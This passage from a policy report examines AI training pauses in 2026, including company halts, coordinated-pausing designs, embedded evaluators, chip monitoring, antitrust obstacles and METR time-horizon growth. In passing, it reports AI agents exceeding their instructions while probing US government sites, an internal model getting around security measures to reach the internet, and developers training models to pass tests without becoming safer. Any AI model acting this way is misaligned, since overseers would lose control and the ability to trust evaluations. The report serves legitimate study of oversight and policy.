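OpenAI paused again two weeks later, though not because of Amodei's essay. On 25 September it disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later it paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI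 guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) instead attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security measures to reach the internet. OpenAI may have been responding to both incidents.

After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. On 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord is the nearest thing so far to collective restraint because competitors made these promises jointly. But the companies can keep all of the reported promises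 while training new models as fast as they like.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) harder to steal and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued.

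Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

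Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). During the wait, Anthropic can still train other models and sell the ones it has already released.

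Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay. A third pointed to sacrifices that would be harder to explain as routine. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

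Anthropic had joined the stock market only eleven days earlier, and its shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but the rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders will punish any company that delays a model. They might react differently if a delay lasted long enough for a rival to take the lead.

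OpenAI replied within hours with its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. He and Brockman did not announce a matching delay.

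### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that companies couldn't build it safely.

His first reason is about holdouts, and a pause that reliably included China would address much of it. The other two would apply even if every developer stopped. Amodei says he would not want a full stop even if everyone cooperated, so he does not seem to be in an assurance game over that. He may well be in an assurance game over a slowdown, which he wants if others join. His position is compatible with Anthropic's offer in June, which concerned a temporary pause that everyone could check, but it suggests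 that the company would accept only a short pause.

### Halts by companies and by the state

As far as the public record shows, frontier AI companies had not undertaken a joint voluntary pause by 5 December 2026. The restraint in 2026 came from decisions by individual companies and interventions by the US government.

| When in 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of its Mythos model | No end date |
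| June | US government | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks |
| By late July | US government | Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Delayed, then split into restricted tiers |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks |
| July or August onwards | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August |
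| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it had more safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date |

The companies' halts began quickly because nobody had to negotiate. OpenAI stopped within hours in September, while the biologists' pauses all took longer to begin after the alarm was raised. But each company chose its own scope and conditions, and neither made its halt depend on the other's. So even if OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay overlapped, they were not a joint pause.

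The US government also acted fast. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. To comply with the export controls, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which they thought had similar capabilities.

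These orders restricted who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training better ones. They were not attempts to slow AI development, which Trump ruled out in September. Abroad, they mainly made other governments nervous about depending on American companies. Britain began to assess what it would lose if cut off, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026). Still, the episode shows that the US government can make a frontier company withdraw a product at short notice, which no group of competitors has done.

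### Self-interest

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He says the company frightens officials into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate smaller competitors. Amodei answered in August that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

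This is a good answer on behalf of start-ups, but it doesn't address competition among the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

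A joint pause would also favour whichever company was ahead when it began, and in September Karpf thought that was Anthropic. Some European biologists had the same suspicion of the Americans in 1974. Anthropic's unilateral delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its calls for everyone to slow down, because a leading company risks its position by stopping alone but keeps it if everyone stops.

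Some critics who share Anthropic's fears object that it is in the race at all. Amodei defends this with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify this. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, citing Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement.

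### Who should decide

Karpf's main objection is that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Karpf doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company unless the government requires the company to admit them and can fine it. He also thinks AI companies shouldn't shape their own regulation, however good their intentions. He cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already do much more to hold them liable for harm.

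The companies say the decision should not be theirs alone. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that OpenAI wanted decisions about the pace of progress to be made through democratic processes. In September, Amodei asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators too. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in November he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also called for the law to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

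The charge that Amodei wants only self-regulation is therefore unfair. Sacks attacks him for wanting a regulator, arguing that AI models would have to queue for approval, like drivers at a licensing office, while China carried on. But until such laws exist, Karpf is right that the companies regulate themselves. In 2013 critics complained that the influenza researchers had judged for themselves whether they had met the condition for resuming work. OpenAI also decided for itself which training could restart, and in January Anthropic will decide whether it has made enough progress on security and alignment to begin pretraining.

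## What a joint pause by AI companies would require

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own training in 2026, each set its own terms. To pause together, companies would have to agree on what triggers the pause, which work stops, who checks compliance, what lifts the pause and who settles disputes. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that covers all of these and is probably still the most developed public design.

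### A failed test as the trigger

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and stops work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
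4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when certain safety thresholds have been reached.

The biologists of 1974 and 2012 wanted work to stop immediately, whereas companies under this scheme would sign first and stop only if a model failed. That should make signing easier, because a company that thinks the danger is remote expects to give up little, and no company knows in advance whose model will fail.

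Alaga and Schuett leave it to later research to define how bad a result must be to count as a failure, and how alike two models must be to count as similar. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts could agree to that without agreeing on a threshold. A joint agreement would have to settle details such as whether a developer could keep training under strict security, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

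Companies could also manipulate the tests. A developer might train its model to pass them without making it safer. A company might also provoke a pause, either to hold its rivals back if it was ahead or to catch up if it was behind. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions secret, so that nobody can train for them, and making the testing transparent enough for others to spot a false alarm. These aims conflict unless an outsider who can see the questions runs the tests.

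The condition for ending a pause is as hard to define as the condition for starting one. Alaga and Schuett think the threshold for resuming might need to be higher than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could fix only the behaviour the original test measured. Developers whose own models had not failed would probably want to resume first. If they had spent the pause improving their methods on small models, capabilities could jump when large-scale training restarted.

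### Which work would stop

Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers stop training and releasing the models concerned, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and hold back related publications. They were less sure about stopping related research. Leaving research out of a pause would matter more now than in 2023, because AI models do much more of it.

A pause on releases alone would keep dangerous models away from criminals, but developers could still use those models to build better ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of some other restrictions using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

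| Restriction | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

Delaying a single training run achieves little because researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime. A waiting period acts directly on recursive self-improvement. The estimates assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout and, for the longer one, that they apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland acknowledges high uncertainty about the longer period's effects, and the ranking is more believable than the exact figures.

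Amodei proposes stopping AI companies at capability thresholds until their safeguards catch up. Lifland would rather limit the computing power they may spend on AI research. Companies could agree on such a limit without agreeing on how dangerous any model was, but it would also slow research that posed no danger.

### From public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ mainly in who can hold a developer to it.

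| Version | What binds a developer | Who checks | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that its competitors also use | The auditor | The auditor |
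| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest option to achieve and the least desirable, because a single developer that ignored the pressure to pause might be enough to cause severe harm. Under a pausing agreement, an independent arbitrator, perhaps a panel of experts, would settle disputes, and a developer that broke the contract would pay a penalty. But courts can rarely force a company to carry out a contract, so a rich developer might pay the penalty and continue its work. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest tying penalties to revenue and making them large enough to deter this.

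They preferred the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. Developers would authorise one auditor to test all their frontier models, tell competitors when a model failed and decide when everyone could resume. In the long run they wanted the law to require pausing, which would also give elected governments a say. They expected legislation to take time.

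Voluntary pausing is roughly what exists today. In September 2026, the sponsors of state AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all the frontier companies to immediately establish a pausing agreement. The companies would jointly negotiate this "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", and outsiders could verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). There is no public evidence that the companies have signed one.

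The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, would be the natural host for an agreement. Alaga and Schuett wanted it to make pausing a condition of membership. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the Forum has instead helped members share information. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any start-up, so even a binding rule would not cover a leading developer.

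Part of the mutual auditor version now exists. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only one organisation, ARC Evals, could act as the auditor. It has since become METR, an independent nonprofit, and by late 2026 it had staff working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But METR has no contract under which a failed test at one company stops work at the other, and no power to decide when work resumes.

### What embedded evaluators can check

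Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the kind of access employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

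Someone with an employee's access could look at a company's schedule of training runs and talk to its engineers to find out whether a run had stopped. Testing finished models can't reveal that. An insider could also check that the model a company tested is the one it releases. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one OpenAI released in 2023. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing hashes of the tested and released models' weights. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.

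But six evaluators are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Judging by the share of its staff who signed the July letter, it has roughly 5,600 employees, or more than 900 for each evaluator. The evaluators could probably confirm that a large training run had stopped, because many employees would know about it. They would have much more trouble finding a small project that a few researchers wanted to hide, or work that a contractor was doing elsewhere. They also can't confirm a pause at any company that hasn't given them access.

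Anthropic compares the METR staff with examiners who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank examiners are backed by government penalties. That is a good reason not to rely on evaluators to restrain a reckless company, but in a joint pause they would have the easier job of telling each company truthfully whether the others have stopped. Companies that want to stop together may need little more than that, since each can respond to a breach by resuming its own work. In that case, OpenAI's right to request delays is a more serious weakness than the lack of penalties, because a company that has stopped training needs to hear about a rival's breach within days.

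### What chip monitoring can check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so outsiders can learn a lot by tracking them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues designed an agreement between states that relies on such tracking in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people.

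Under the plan, governments would find existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and intelligence, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement would prohibit training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train its R1 model. Small clusters could safely go unmonitored because 16 chips, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴.

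Inspectors could use this monitoring to confirm that no large training run was under way at a known site, without seeing the company's code or model weights. They would miss chips that nobody had found. They also could not tell whether researchers had discovered how to train a better model with the same computing power, and such discoveries would make the limits less protective over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well.

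Inspectors also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users). Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. A waiting period would be even harder to verify by inspecting chips, because a model writing code for its developer's next model uses them in much the same way as one writing code for a customer. Embedded evaluators are better suited to checking this because they can see what the model is working on.

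### Why a joint pause could break US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category, because they let competitors charge customers more for less. A joint pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

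Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that it was bad in their industry. AI companies that defended a joint pause on safety grounds would be making a similar argument.

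Felstead acknowledges that courts might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out would take years of litigation. Winning plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

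The risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses alone under public pressure makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. A pausing agreement carries the most. Alaga and Schuett hoped that companies could avoid the problem by signing separate contracts with a third party, the mutual auditor. Felstead finds this arrangement easier to defend, but notes that one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

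The terms that competing AI companies would need in order to trust one another to pause would also help prove in an antitrust case that they had an agreement. A court would look for a commitment, a duty to notify the others, a way of checking compliance and a penalty for violations. The biologists of 1974 could publish a signed request for a moratorium because they had no products to withhold from customers. AI companies that did the same would give plaintiffs evidence to use against them.

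Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They say this would make their AI subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs have no leaked documents, but their complaint says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

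The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

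The case looks weak on one point, because the public statements, including praise for a rival's essay, don't commit any company to a particular slowdown or to selling less. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, but it doesn't show what the companies agreed to. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even a conditional public offer to pause.

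### Guidance, exemption or mandate

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could say which kinds of safety cooperation they would not challenge. In late 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on an update. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a proposed arrangement. Getting one often takes months, according to Just Security.

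In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, a panel of antitrust experts considered what the law should do if AI companies agreed to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of agreeing on anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that after the *Professional Engineers* case, officials may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

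Guidance would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. Only Congress could block such cases. On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), to protect companies that cooperate against AI security risks, including AI that people can no longer control. The bill would let companies agree to delay the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce such risks. They would first have to tell the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and what they planned to restrict.

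The companies could begin a pause the day they gave notice, without waiting for approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. That could be difficult for a leading company that would profit from halting its rivals' progress. The Justice Department could also seek a court order against a pause that seemed likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

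The department would have to keep the notice secret. Secrecy might encourage companies to be frank about dangerous capabilities, but the public might not learn what they had agreed to stop. By contrast, anyone could read the terms of the 1974 and 2012 moratoria.

Just Security's article is the fullest public defence of the bill, but its authors' organisation advised the sponsors. The article argues that antitrust fears already prevent modest cooperation. For example, a company that alone gave the government 90 days to examine each new model before release would fall behind, and an agreement among several companies to do so might be illegal.

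AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, but opponents doubt their motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360 reported in October that the Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

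In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of annual defence legislation. By early December, no public record showed either chamber passing one. The proposed exemption is modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. That law's own future was uncertain. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap kept its protections in force only until 11 December.

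Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that even the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking the government for regulation. But a pause required by law would no longer be voluntary, and in June Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

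An American antitrust exemption would not apply abroad. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the EU's top antitrust official has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### China and open-weight developers

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought people worried too much about China catching up during a pause. They expected pauses to be short and US export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. They also thought Chinese companies, fearing trouble with the Communist Party, had less incentive to build frontier language models.

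The last of these reasons has not held up. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now lead by only 4 to 6. The chip argument is stronger, since Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Whether a pause would be short enough depends on what the companies want it to achieve.

Meserole partly blames distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable when developing its Kimi K3 model.

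Distillation makes a joint pause on releases more useful than a solo one. If only one leading American company held back its new models, Chinese laboratories could copy comparable ones from its competitors, whereas a pause by all of them would leave nothing better to copy than the models already released. However, nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying, and its laboratories also do their own research.

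Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models, because a developer that discovers a danger can't withdraw a model people have already downloaded. It also can't rely on having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, since users can cheaply undo that training. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. So when American companies stop because a closed model has become dangerous, a similar model may be free to download in less than half a year.

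Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, though OpenAI has released open-weight models too. A developer that sells access to its models can join a pause by waiting, but one that has built its following by giving models away would have to change how it works.

### Would an American pause be enough?

The case for starting with American companies is that they lead the field and could stop without waiting for diplomats. Amodei argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong in training. He thinks they could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead.

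If American companies are L months ahead and slow to a fraction r of their normal speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead runs out after L / (1 − r) months. By then, the American companies are L months behind where they would otherwise have been, whatever the value of r. With a five-month lead, they could stop completely for five months or work at half speed for ten, and either would delay the frontier by five months. The slowdown would give researchers longer to study the models as they improve.

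To gain an extra year or two, American companies would need a longer lead, or Chinese companies would have to slow down too. Both could happen to some extent without an agreement. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead, and Chinese laboratories that rely on distillation would slow down when American releases did. But these effects would have to more than double the delay to gain even one year.

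Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. On this view, the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refuses, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing the lead.

Scher and colleagues also estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. They think a pause by the United States and China alone would last until developers elsewhere caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a worldwide agreement in which each can independently verify the other's compliance. They admit that the United States would give up its lead, that sensitive information could be exposed, and that the agreement lacks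 political support today. The Toda Peace Institute, which also considers a coalition of democracies insufficient, proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks.

The two sides largely agree on the size of the American lead but disagree about how long researchers need to make AI safe, which nobody knows. If a few months would be enough, American companies could pause without China. But Amodei hopes for a year or two, and on current estimates of the lead, even that would probably require Chinese restraint.

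An American pause could still help bring about a wider one, depending on how the companies verified it. The Chinese government is unlikely to give METR's staff free access to its laboratories, or to trust their reports on American ones. Methods of monitoring chips would be easier to share, because each country could inspect the equipment itself.

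## Whether a voluntary pause could come soon enough and last long enough

If American companies paused alone, Chinese companies would probably catch up in a few months, so the American companies would have to start quickly and achieve something in that time. The biology cases show how fast scientists have organised a pause, and the growth of AI capabilities gives a rough idea of how far AI would advance during similar delays.

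### The biologists' timetable

| Interval | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 bird flu | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to call | 13 months | 4 months | 3.5 months |
| Call to halt | Very short, as far as anyone knows | Same day, for the signatories | No agreed halt |
| Halt to lifting | 7 months | 12 months | None |
| Call to enforceable rules | 23 months | 13 months | Just under 2 years, in China |

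The intervals are counted from when the alarm was raised, taken here as the vote at the Gordon Conference in June 1973, Fouchier's talk in Malta in September 2011 and the news of the births of gene-edited babies in November 2018. Counting from earlier dates would make the interval three years for recombinant DNA and four for gene editing. The short intervals show how fast scientists acted once many of them were worried, which for gene editing was after the babies had been born.

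Some form of enforceable rules followed each call for a moratorium within two years, but these rules were national. American officials could withhold grants and Chinese courts could imprison people without first persuading another government. International agreements took longer. The Biological Weapons Convention took about six years from the start of negotiations to entry into force, and the Cartagena Protocol took a little over seven.

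Three cases are too few for a meaningful average, and they are well documented because they became famous. The table can't include worries that never led to a call for a pause, since they have no interval from alarm to call, and calls that everyone ignored are easily forgotten. The typical attempt at a pause is therefore probably slower and less successful than these three.

There has already been more than one call for an AI pause, but getting companies to stop together is slow. The Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, and 44 months later the frontier companies had still not paused jointly. Yet OpenAI stopped training within hours when it had its own reasons. The biologists stopped soon after the calls to do so because they were giving up little or were halting their own work, but neither is true of AI companies asked to stop together.

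### What the same delays would mean for AI

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than the expert.

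If the time horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. The table applies this formula to the three intervals from alarm to call, given slightly more precisely here.

| Delay | T = 7 months | T = 4 months | T = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 months (recombinant DNA) | 3.7 times | 10 times | 13 times |
| 4.2 months (H5N1) | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
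| 3.5 months (gene-edited babies) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

In the first version of its data, METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Four months is a round figure for a faster pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. If time horizons sped up equally, they would double every three and a half months. METR would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before.

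The last column uses a doubling time that is a tenth shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four months, agents that could manage an eight-hour task when the alarm was raised could manage about 80 hours of work, or two working weeks, by the time a call as slow as the one in 1974 appeared. If the call came as quickly as the one in 2012, they could manage about two days' work. If one company paused while an equally capable rival continued at this pace, the rival's time horizon would grow to 3.4 times its original length in seven months and eight times in twelve.

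Over the six years that the Biological Weapons Convention took, the same formula gives growth by a factor of about 260,000. The length of task AI can do would go from eight hours to roughly a thousand working years. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a treaty negotiated at the usual speed could not be based on what AI can do when the talks begin.

### What time horizons leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. METR expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

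Long tasks are especially hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that time-horizon figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its January 2026 task set included 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction while hardly changing the doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

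A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

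A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, whereas METR tests how well an agent does on an assigned task. Amodei worries about a future swarm that is more capable but no better aligned. If alignment and security improved as quickly as capabilities, a tenfold increase might add little risk. The growth table is best read as evidence that the models companies are negotiating over could be out of date before they sign.

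Forecasts of particular dangers give firmer deadlines, though not necessarily more reliable ones. In September 2026 Amodei thought a dangerous swarm might be six to twelve months away. A pause called within four months would meet that deadline, but one that took thirteen months to call would not. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If a group first raised the alarm in December 2026 and moved at the pace of the 1970s biologists, it would not publish its call for a pause until January 2028.

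### Why a pause may delay danger by less than its own length

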